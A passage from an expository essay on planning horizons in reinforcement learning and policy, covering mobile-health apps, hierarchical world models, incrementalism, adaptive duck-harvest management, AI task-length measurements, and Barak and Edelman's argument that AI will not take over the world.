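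In simulations based on the earlier trial, this method earned a higher total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of the 37 participants. The two methods also estimated immediate effects differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accounting for burden. Liao and colleagues also report that seven of the first eight people in a pilot took more steps in the half hours after decision times than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions, but the pilot had no comparison group.

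One pilot participant responded well at first, but the estimated effect of suggestions began to fall around 10 July. The app didn't clearly reduce the probability of sending them until about 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the term for delayed effects needed improvement. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the version that ran in the field added a long-run value, estimated from the first trial, to its reward for immediate steps.

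Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, used a simpler correction for Oralytics, an app that can send a message before each of two daily brushing times. The reward is the quality of the next brushing session minus a penalty for sending a message. Quality is the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, capped at 180.

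There is no penalty for not sending a message. Sending one carries a penalty of 100 if the person has been brushing well and has received messages at more than about half of the decision times in the past week. A further 100 applies if that share is above about 80 per cent, however well the person has been brushing. When both penalties apply, the total is 200, so no improvement in the next session could justify another message.

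Trella and colleagues compared different penalties for sending messages in simulated trials with 72 people over 70 days. Simulated people who received too many messages became less responsive for at least a week. Brushing was worst in every setting when there was no penalty. However, the simulation made people less responsive under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty. It also used recordings of people who had never received a message, so the designers had to assume how messages would affect them. The result therefore shows that the penalty helps if messages burden people in the way the designers assumed.

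The real trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula for the trial's reward. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the algorithm had learned when messages work. For example, it learned that an evening message helped people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. A morning message did not help people who were brushing almost perfectly, had received more messages and opened the app.

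The researchers checked these patterns by rerunning the algorithm in simulations where messages had no effect in the situation being studied. A third pattern that had also looked like learning was probably due to chance. The analysis didn't compare versions with and without the cost, so it can't show whether the cost improved brushing. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that rewards in this field are often short-term measures of behaviour, and improving them may not improve lasting health.

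### Long-run averages

Another method is to drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Draining the reservoir then has a value of 0, because a single reward of 10 adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps, and steady use has a value of 1.

*Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used data from the first HeartSteps trial to estimate the long-run average result of policies the trial had not tested. On a logarithmic scale of step counts, the estimate was 3.155 for a policy that sent suggestions depending on the person's location and 2.962 for sending nothing, a difference of about 55 steps per half hour. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference on the logarithmic scale ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so the policy may have had no effect. *Batch Policy Learning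 in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) used data from the same app to learn a policy that maximises the long-run average.

A long-run average gives no weight to anything that happens only once. If draining the reservoir gave a reward of 1,000, it would be the better choice at the true discount factor of 0.99, but a planner that maximised the long-run average would still not drain it. The method therefore suits goals that concern a steady state, such as a lasting habit.

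A designer can apply the discount factor to longer steps instead of removing it. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, do this for a new trial of the HeartSteps app with 75 people over 36 weeks. The app decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion. The goal is to improve a weekly measure of how people feel about being active. The learner discounts only between weeks.

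According to a diagram drawn by experts, a suggestion can raise the next week's score on this measure by making activity more enjoyable, but lower the score a week later by making the app seem less useful. A bandit that used only the next week's score would count the benefit but miss the burden. Data about burden are sparse, so Liu and colleagues estimate its effects from an earlier trial and keep those estimates fixed.

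### World models with more than one time scale

In these health apps, people choose which slow quantities matter, but a hierarchical world model can learn some of them from data. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains two models on recordings of robots. The fine model predicts the next moment, while the coarse one can jump up to two seconds ahead in a single prediction, using a short code that summarises all the robot's movements during the jump. The planner uses the coarse model to find a route to the goal, uses the fine model to reach the first point on that route, and then plans again.

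To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model needed up to 16 consecutive steps and the coarse model needed one. Although both models learned from the same recordings, the fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead and the coarse model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds.

A real robot arm then had to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, guided only by a picture of the result. Using the coarse and fine models together, it succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with a cup and 60 per cent with a box. With the fine model alone it never succeeded, because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and a planner that only moves closer to the goal won't do that. The coarse model helped most on long tasks. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, adding it raised the success rate from 84 to 89 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17 to 61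 per cent when it was 75 steps away.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) also lets each level learn its own description of the world. Each level's steps are twice as long as those of the level below. In one test, an agent shares four rooms with a dot that drifts smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. The dot's next position is usually predictable, but its position many steps later is not. The higher levels kept the agent's position and gradually lost the dot's. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, they kept the ant's location and lost the position of its legs.

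The ant reached its goal in 73 per cent of attempts with three levels and 18 per cent with one, and the three-level planner needed less computation. Zhang and colleagues also tried planning at the finest time scale while scoring the results with a higher level's description. The three-level model then succeeded in at most 22 per cent of attempts, so most of the gain required planning in longer steps as well.

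The higher levels dropped unpredictable detail only when the fastest part of the scene changed at least about twice as fast as the slowest. The approach also needs sufficiently long recordings. On the block-pushing task, performance fell with three or four levels, probably because many recordings were too short to use. The four-level model was left with 14 per cent of the training data. The tasks were also short, so the results support coarse prediction but don't show that a learned model can find facts about the next decade by itself.

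### Coarse predictions that are confidently wrong

Coarse predictions can be wrong, like detailed ones, and a planner that relies on them for a long plan may make a larger mistake. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a coarse level to an existing world model for the same block-pushing task, which at first made results worse at every distance. The table gives success rates for the two longer distances.

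| Method | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Fine model only | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Coarse level added, with free search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Coarse level added, with search close to the recordings | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, but following the first coarse plan to the end | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The planner had exploited the coarse model's errors. When Caselli and colleagues gave the coarse model real sequences of movements, its prediction error was 0.081 for the first stage and 0.216 for the second. When the planner could choose any sequence, the error was 0.347 for the first stage and only 0.011 for the second. Its plans seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through intermediate positions that were useless as targets.

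Keeping the search close to movements in the recordings produced better targets. With that change, following the first coarse plan to the end helped at 50 steps but hurt at 75. Caselli and colleagues think the plan was no longer reliable at 75 steps.

People also make confident long-range predictions that fail. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, and the economist Julian Simon bet that they would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten for the bet. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in the next ten years, but the prices of all five metals fell after inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Ehrlich's forecast relied on a true coarse fact, that the Earth contains a limited amount of copper. It failed because a limited supply need not raise prices within ten years, when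 people can open new mines and switch to other materials.

Being wrong about the reservoir could also cause a large loss. If a drained reservoir refilled within a month, draining it every month would be worth 1,000. A manager who wrongly believed it would stay empty would lose 900 by using it steadily, ten times the loss from draining a reservoir that never refills.

Now suppose the manager thinks there is a chance q that the reservoir will always refill within a month, and that otherwise it never will. Draining it once to find out is worth 10 + 990q on average, which is more than the 100 from steady use if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A long horizon therefore protects the reservoir only if the manager is at least 91 per cent sure that it would stay empty.

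This is a reason to check the coarse fact carefully and to state how certain it is. The manager can usually check it without draining anything, by looking at what happened to similar reservoirs. It is not a reason to lower the planning discount factor, because a planner with a factor of 0.8 would drain the reservoir even if it were certain that the water would never return.

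## Acting in small steps and correcting course: incrementalism, adaptive management and replanning

Draining the reservoir is a single large step that nobody can undo. Many decisions are easier to correct, and institutions often handle them by making a small change, observing the result and planning again. Whether this amounts to planning with a short horizon depends on what the planner considers before each step.

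### Muddling through

The classic defence of this method is Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), an article about how governments make policy. Lindblom imagines an administrator who must set policy on inflation. A complete analysis would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings. It would then list every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, and pick the one with the best predicted results. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts from fundamentals each time.

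Alternatively, the administrator could aim to keep prices level, weigh that against one or two other goals, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. The chosen policy will only partly succeed, so the administrator expects to keep repeating the comparison. Lindblom called this the branch method.

Lindblom thought the root method was impossible for complex problems, however much time an administrator had. The method requires more information and reasoning power than anyone has, and people disagree about how to rank values, though they can often agree on a particular policy. The branch method deliberately ignores some important consequences. Lindblom defended this by arguing that almost every interest has some group or agency looking after it, so someone will usually object to a harm that the administrator missed.

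Lindblom also argued that small steps limit mistakes. Administrators can judge what the next step is likely to do from earlier steps of the same kind, and they do not have to predict the effects of a big jump. Each step tests the predictions behind the last one, and they can often correct an error quickly. For an agent with a learned world model, the equivalent is to stay close to the states in its data and collect more data at every step. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) recommends the same incremental approach for American weapons programmes.

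The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a similar case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the Utopian engineer, who needs a blueprint of the ideal society before taking any practical step, with the piecemeal engineer, who makes limited reforms to remove the most urgent evils. A sweeping reform changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. But Popper added that a piecemeal engineer may have a blueprint in mind, so taking small steps doesn't rule out thinking about the distant future.

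In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected that Lindblom's method works only under three conditions. Present policies must be broadly satisfactory, and both the problem and the means of dealing with it must stay much the same over time. A government facing a new disease meets none of these conditions and has no present policy worth adjusting. Dror also feared that Lindblom's article would give officials an excuse for inertia.

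Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that small steps need not mean slow change, because a rapid series of them can change a policy more than a once-in-a-generation reform. He attributed delay in the United States mainly to the number of people who could veto a change. He also distinguished the size of a step from the amount of thought behind it, and recommended speculating about distant futures as well as analysing small changes. Bendor (2015) writes in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its main elements are thriving in many applied fields, often combined with the kind of optimisation Lindblom thought impractical.

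### Looking far ahead and committing briefly

Control engineers combine small steps with course correction in model predictive control, which replans after every action and became common in oil refineries and chemical plants from the 1970s. They also call it receding-horizon control, because the end of the planning window moves forward with each step.

Suppose a building's floor heating takes three hours to warm the rooms, and the staff arrive at eight. A controller that looks 12 hours ahead and replans every hour will plan to start the heating at five. If the night turns out colder than forecast, it will detect the falling temperature and start earlier. A controller that makes the same plan the evening before and never checks it will start at five regardless, and the rooms will be cold. A controller that replans every hour but looks only one hour ahead will start at seven, which is too late,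 because until then its plan covers only time when the building is empty.

The one-hour controller measures the temperature as often as the successful one but fails because its look-ahead is too short. The controller that never checks its plan looks far enough ahead but fails because its commitment period is too long. A short commitment period lets a controller correct for the model's errors without discarding its correct predictions about later consequences, as a short look-ahead does.

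The difference can matter much more when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a population of 1,000 birds grows by 5 per cent a year before the hunting season, but its managers believe it grows by 10 per cent. Two managers want the largest yearly quota the population can sustain indefinitely, so both start with a quota of 100 birds. One keeps that quota for 50 years. The other counts the birds after the first season, finds 950 instead of 1,000, works out the true growth rate and cuts the quota to 47 or 48. A third manager also counts the birds every year but wants only to maximise that year's harvest.

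| What the manager plans for | Commitment period | Birds taken in 50 years | Birds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future years | 50 years | 1,421 | 0 |
| All future years | 1 year | About 2,430 | 950 |
| The present year | 1 year | 1,050 | 0 |

The manager who plans only for the current year takes every bird in the first season, and would do so even with a perfect model. The next count then comes too late to help. The manager who never checks the count runs out of birds in the 15th year.

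A single count would not reveal the growth rate of a real population, because weather changes from year to year and counts contain errors. Wildlife managers therefore have to learn from many noisy results, and some have organised their decisions to make this easier.

### Policies as experiments

The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues called this approach adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters developed its mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Managers write down competing models of how a forest, river or animal population works, choose a policy, and predict its results under each model. They monitor what happens and give more weight to the models that predicted it best. Muddling through also involves learning from results, but it doesn't require anyone to state a prediction.

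One of the longest-running adaptive management programmes sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States. Every year since 1995, the government has chosen from a few options, currently a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration corridors, the three open seasons last 30, 45 and 60 days. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), hunters are expected to kill about 5.5 per cent of adult male mallards from the middle of the continent in a restrictive season and 11 per cent in a liberal one.

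The programme aims to maximise the total long-term harvest of these mallards, which is possible only if the population survives. Its software calculates the best option for every combination of mallard and pond numbers, taking into account the effects on all later seasons. Ponds matter because ducks breed better in wet years. For the 2025 season, with 5 million ponds, the rule was to close the season at 4 million mallards or fewer, make it restrictive between 4.25 and 4.75 million, moderate at 5 million and liberal from 5.25 million upwards. The surveys had found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the season was liberal. The programme therefore looks ahead without limit but commits to each decision for only one season.

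### What the duck programme learned

When the programme began, biologists disagreed about whether hunting added to natural deaths (additive mortality) or partly replaced them, with fewer of the remaining ducks dying of other causes. They also disagreed about whether breeding success fell steeply or only slightly as the population grew. Combining these possibilities gave four models, each with a starting weight of 25 per cent.

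Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, reported that by 2000 the model with additive mortality and a steep fall in breeding success had a weight of 92 per cent. They warned that the weights compare the models only with each other, so the leading model could still predict badly. They also thought the weights had moved too fast, because the updating procedure left out some sources of error.

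Both concerns were justified. In 2002, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service corrected the models, which had overestimated the mallards' growth rate by 11 per cent, and began to include all sources of prediction error when it updated the weights. *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions* (2002) found much less evidence for the leading model after these changes. By 2007, models with a steep fall in breeding success had only 10 per cent of the weight, and models with additive mortality had 60 per cent, which the Service described as equivocal. Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, says the new weights led to a more cautious policy than in the programme's early years.

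Yearly feedback had therefore favoured one model strongly for several years, partly because of an error in the models. An ensemble of world models can fail in the same way when all its members share a mistake. The programme recovered because people compared the predictions with the actual counts and rebuilt the models. Williams and Brown (2018) argue that learning about the set-up of a decision, such as its objectives and options, is at least as important as learning about the resource.

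Knowing the right model turned out to matter less than the designers expected. Johnson and colleagues calculated that managers who knew which of the four original models was correct could expect an average harvest of 1.64 million mallards a year. Managers who always weighted the models equally could expect 1.62 million, because their rule would still respond to each year's count. For the same reason, the programme would gain little from active adaptive management, Walters's term for choosing some seasons partly to learn from them. These estimates assume that one of the four models is right.

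The programme is also limited as an experiment because its rule has called for a liberal season every year since the late 1990s. Managers have therefore not observed how many mid-continent mallards hunters kill in a moderate or restrictive season under the present rules, and they rely on estimates based on earlier beliefs about how the seasons differ.

Feedback has also become slower. Since the mid-2010s, officials have chosen each season's rules the previous autumn, before seeing the spring survey. The optimisation now allows for this delay, and simulations suggested that the delay would make little difference to performance. In 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service also decided to issue its hunting regulations as a memorandum once every three years, which simplifies the paperwork. It will still decide harvest levels annually and can revise the memorandum early, so the commitment period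 for the harvest itself is no longer than before.

*Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) estimates the mallard population in the main survey area at 5.9 million, 11 per cent below 2025 and 26 per cent below the long-term average. *Waterfowl Season Outlook* (Murphey, 2026) reports that this is the lowest number since 1993, and that officials are still expected to recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28. Scientists at Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, blame several years of drought, not hunting. The programme's models support this explanation, but data from many liberal seasons in a row are weak evidence about how much a shorter season would help.

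A drier climate would test how well the programme plans ahead, as well as how well it adjusts to new data. Runge and Ashander (2023) found that, in theory, the best harvest policy in a rapidly changing environment can anticipate the change, and that doing so can bring benefits. They recommend studying how this works where managers count the animals and update their rules less often than every year.

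The programme's clearest success may be political. Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, say that it reduced long-standing conflict over hunting rules. But it did not settle what the rules should achieve. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, considered unresolved disagreements about how to value and share the harvest the greatest threat to the programme. This is close to Lindblom's point about ranking values.

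### How often adaptive management succeeds

Most attempts at adaptive management get much less far. In *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large-scale experiments, and only two of those were statistically well designed. Most of the others had disappeared without visible results or were stuck endlessly refining their models. Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters considered more than 100 attempts and judged that most had failed, mainly because nobody had paid for enough monitoring, officials would not admit uncertainty, or no one would do the hard work of leading the project.

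Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems*, found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. In a 2023 review, *Understanding and Overcoming Obstacles in Adaptive Management*, Månsson and colleagues traced the difficulties to laws, institutions and ecosystems as well as to the process.

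These figures count the projects that got as far as acting and measuring, and don't show whether animals or rivers benefited. They still matter to anyone who plans to correct mistakes later, because the correction often never happens. The duck programme started with unusual advantages. Officials already had to set hunting rules every year, they had only a few options, and aerial surveys had counted the ducks since 1955.

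### When small steps protect

Small steps protect against a faulty model if the planner can reverse them, if feedback arrives before much harm builds up, and if the system has no threshold beyond which it suddenly changes.

The effect of slow feedback is easy to calculate. Suppose a mistaken policy does harm at a rate of h a month. The manager reviews it every c months, the harm becomes visible d months after it happens, and ending the policy takes another r months. By then, the policy can have done harm of up to

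h × (c + d + r).

If d and r are both one month, reviewing the policy monthly instead of yearly cuts the worst case from 14h to 3h. But if the harm takes 20 years to appear, the same change only cuts it from 253h to 242h. Asbestos is such a hazard. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres, so yearly medical checks on new asbestos workers would have reassured their employers for a long time.

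The feedback also has to be accurate. Canada committed to each quota for northern cod off Newfoundland for only one year. Scientists estimated the number of fish partly from the catches of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because crews were good at finding the dense shoals that remained. At the end of the 1980s, scientists realised they had greatly overestimated the stock. Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992 and did not end the moratorium until 2024.

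Thresholds can also make accurate feedback misleading. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while nearby farms use more and more fertiliser, then quickly turn green with algae. Cutting fertiliser use back to its level just before the change often doesn't make the water clear again. Each increase before the threshold makes the next one seem safe, so a planner who learns only from past steps becomes more confident as the danger grows. A planner who knows that shallow lakes behave this way can stop well short of the threshold, but has to learn this from other lakes.

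### The tyranny of small decisions

Small steps can also add up to great damage even when each one is harmless. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), using the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Most travellers drove, flew or took the bus, which made sense for each journey. But together these choices left the railway without enough income, and the town lost its only reliable connection in bad weather. Kahn thought people might have paid to keep the railway open, but nobody had asked them to choose between having a railway and not having one.

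The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, hundreds of landowners in Connecticut and Massachusetts each converted a small piece of coastal marsh, and together they destroyed about half of the two states' marshes without anyone planning it. Odum wanted planners and politicians to consider the combined effects of such decisions, which requires looking beyond the next decision.

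The same thing can happen with a single decision-maker. Suppose the bird population in the earlier example starts with a sustainable quota of 50. A new manager who cares only about the current year's harvest is allowed to raise the quota by up to 10 per cent a year, and does so every year. The first increase adds five birds to the harvest, and the population falls from 1,000 to 995. After ten years it is about 570, and in the 14th year hunters shoot the last bird. The limit on each increase slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A manager who looked 20 years ahead and expected the increases to continue would foresee the collapse in the first year.

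In a collapse this slow, feedback still gives the manager more than ten chances to stop, and a manager with a longer look-ahead would take one of them. But early steps often make later ones harder to avoid. A town that has closed its railway may build on the land, and its residents will buy cars and move to places they can reach only by road.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem and recommended choosing options that are quick and cheap to correct if they turn out to be mistaken.

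In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge listed features that make a technology hard to correct, such as large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. Nuclear power has all of them. If a power station takes ten years to build, its operators learn almost nothing during that time about how it performs, and abandoning the design wastes most of the money. A company that builds small units in a year can change the design nine times before the large station opens.

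Collingridge's advice depends less on forecasting than the root method does, but it still requires looking far ahead. Before taking a step, the planner has to judge how hard it will be to reverse in ten or twenty years, when other people and investments may depend on it. A planner that considers only the next step would rate a lease and a demolition equally if they brought the same reward this year, even though the demolition is harder to reverse.

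## What happens to the case for a short horizon as world models improve

Almost every result in favour of a low planning discount factor depends on the agent having a poor model. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data. Gabaix and Laibson's as-if discounting vanishes when forecasts become perfect, and Ni and colleagues' agents could use rollouts of hundreds of steps when the rollouts stopped only where the models disagreed. These results suggest that the case for a short horizon is temporary, because more data and better training methods reduce the model errors that a short horizon protects against. The best planning discount factor should therefore rise towards the true one, and once it gets there, a shorter horizon only reduces reward.

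The argument for planning further ahead as the agent learns assumes that errors shrink, but some don't. Petrik and Scherrer's Tetris program, for example, made errors that more play would not have removed. Even when errors shrink, the agent may not be able to plan much further ahead, because how far it can plan also depends on how fast errors grow along a rollout.

### Learning from related tasks

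An agent can improve its model without more data about the task it faces. In *POMRL*, an agent faces a series of tasks that have the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different transition probabilities, much like a delivery robot that moves from one office building to another. In each new building, the robot gets m samples of every action in every state, which may be too few for long plans. It also has the average of the frequencies it observed in earlier buildings, and it mixes the two:

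estimate = α × (average over earlier tasks) + (1 − α) × (frequencies in this task).

Let σ be the most by which a transition probability in any task can differ from the central value that the tasks share. After t tasks, the weight on past experience is

α = 1/(σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1).

With σ = 0.1 and five samples per action, α is 0.91 after one task and approaches 0.95 as tasks accumulate. With 1,000 samples per action, α stays below 0.1 because the robot has enough data from the current building to rely on.

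The bound on average planning loss across tasks has the same two parts as the 2015 bound, but the part due to model error also falls with the number of tasks. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of states, for σ = 0.1 and m = 5 the uncertainty that multiplies the squared horizon is about 0.65 with one task and 0.17 with 100. The best horizon under such a bound is roughly inversely proportional to this uncertainty, so experience of 100 tasks justifies planning almost four times as far ahead as experience of one.

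But the uncertainty never falls below about 0.12, however many tasks the agent has seen, so the horizon can grow at most about 5.6 times this way. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. For example, the robot can't learn whether this building's fire door sticks by training in a thousand other buildings.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Language models, which learn from a very wide range of text and tasks, now give some evidence of how far this kind of progress can go. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent has an even chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can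 check the results.

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra called the prediction much too conservative. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks in the test were long enough to be hard for it. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

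The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

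Results from inside AI companies are much less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' own data on real research work with estimates of METR's measure based on general benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, reports that models still did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design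 new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

A long task horizon is not the same as a long planning horizon. METR stresses that its figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works on its own. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent doing this gets feedback after every attempt and can replan, so it may finish a 12-hour task without predicting 12 hours ahead. The figures do show that agents can pursue one aim through many dependent steps.

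Forecasting tests are closer to long-range prediction, since the forecaster cannot influence the result or try again. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual program. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench.

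The summer questions resolved within months. Nobody can yet score a 2026 program's forecasts for 2036, so these results are evidence of better prediction only at short and medium range.

### How much further a better model can look

Suppose the delivery robot can tolerate an error of 1 m in its predicted position. The table shows how many steps it can safely predict on the three floors described earlier, for models of increasing precision. As before, L is the factor by which each step multiplies existing errors.

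| Largest error in one step | Floor slopes towards the middle (L = 0.9) | Flat floor (L = 1) | Floor slopes towards the walls (L = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | No limit | 100 steps | 36 steps |
| 1 mm | No limit | 1,000 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.1 mm | No limit | 10,000 steps | 127 steps |
| 0.01 mm | No limit | 100,000 steps | 174 steps |

Errors add up on the flat floor, so halving the error doubles the usable horizon. If the errors are random and independent, some cancel out, and halving the typical error makes the horizon about four times as long. The simulation lemma gives the same trade-off between model error and horizon as the table if we measure the value error as a share of the highest possible value. A model that misplaces 0.1 per cent of probability per step has about the same limit on its value error at an effective horizon of 100 steps as a model that misplaces 1 per cent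 has at ten.

On the floor that slopes towards the walls, an error doubles about every 14 steps. Making the model a thousand times more precise halves the error about ten times, so it extends the horizon by only about 140 steps, however good the model already is. The error of an estimated average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so each extra 14 steps requires quadrupling the data. Extending the horizon from 36 steps to 174 would take about a million times as much data.

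In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson use the weather as their main example of a chaotic system, one in which uncertainty grows exponentially. They put the limit of useful weather simulations at about ten days. Forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because computing power grows exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder. Even if someone could measure the atmosphere to one part in a billion, the error would reach full size after about 30 doublings.

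The growth in AI agents' task length looks more like the case where the error rate stays constant during a task. If an agent has the same chance of an unrecoverable mistake in every hour of work, a 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of five hours implies a chance of about 13 per cent an hour, and a horizon of 12 hours implies about 6 per cent. Doubling the horizon then only requires halving the rate of mistakes.

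The data fit this picture only roughly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so some tasks were beyond it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily after that. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

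### Better predictions, worse plans

The calculation so far assumes that a model with a smaller one-step error is also better for long-range planning. A test from August 2026 is a counterexample. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) independently rebuilt LeWorldModel, a world model that turns each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. Singh tested it on TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a goal in an arena with two rooms and one door.

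When the goal was 25 frames away, the best rebuilt version reached it in 94 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 84 per cent for the version the original researchers released. Singh then compared three versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. At the short distance, more accurate versions succeeded more often.

With the goal 100 frames away and 150 steps allowed, this order no longer held. The two most accurate versions succeeded in 26 and 14 per cent of attempts and finished farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random. The least accurate version succeeded in 80 per cent.

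Singh's result comes from one toy task and one training run per version. The longest recordings have only 101 frames, so the distant goals could come only from episodes in which the data-collecting agent ran out of time, and these may not be typical. Singh also reports that a 39-percentage-point advantage in a separate planning test became a 6-point disadvantage with another version of the model, and warns against treating effects seen in one version as properties of the method.

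An engineer cannot safely lengthen the horizon just because one-step predictions have improved. In Talvitie's shooting game, a model with the lowest one-step error possible for its design can be useless for planning. The engineer has to test the plans at the horizon the agent will use, which takes longer and costs more as that horizon grows.

### Does unpredictability limit the value of looking ahead?

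Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that skill gives less and less advantage as the horizon lengthens, however good the model is. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage disappears at longer ranges. They expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. They therefore expect AI systems to have their greatest advantage at some "not-too-long horizon".

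They therefore compare two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the AI firm would do much better, citing Swedish army entrance tests in which the future heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that if the ability to process information decided who succeeds at long-range decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

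Barak and Edelman add that training itself may favour short horizons. If an agent gets its reward only at the end of a task, and every step carries some chance of a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With a 1 per cent chance per step, 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survives 1,000.

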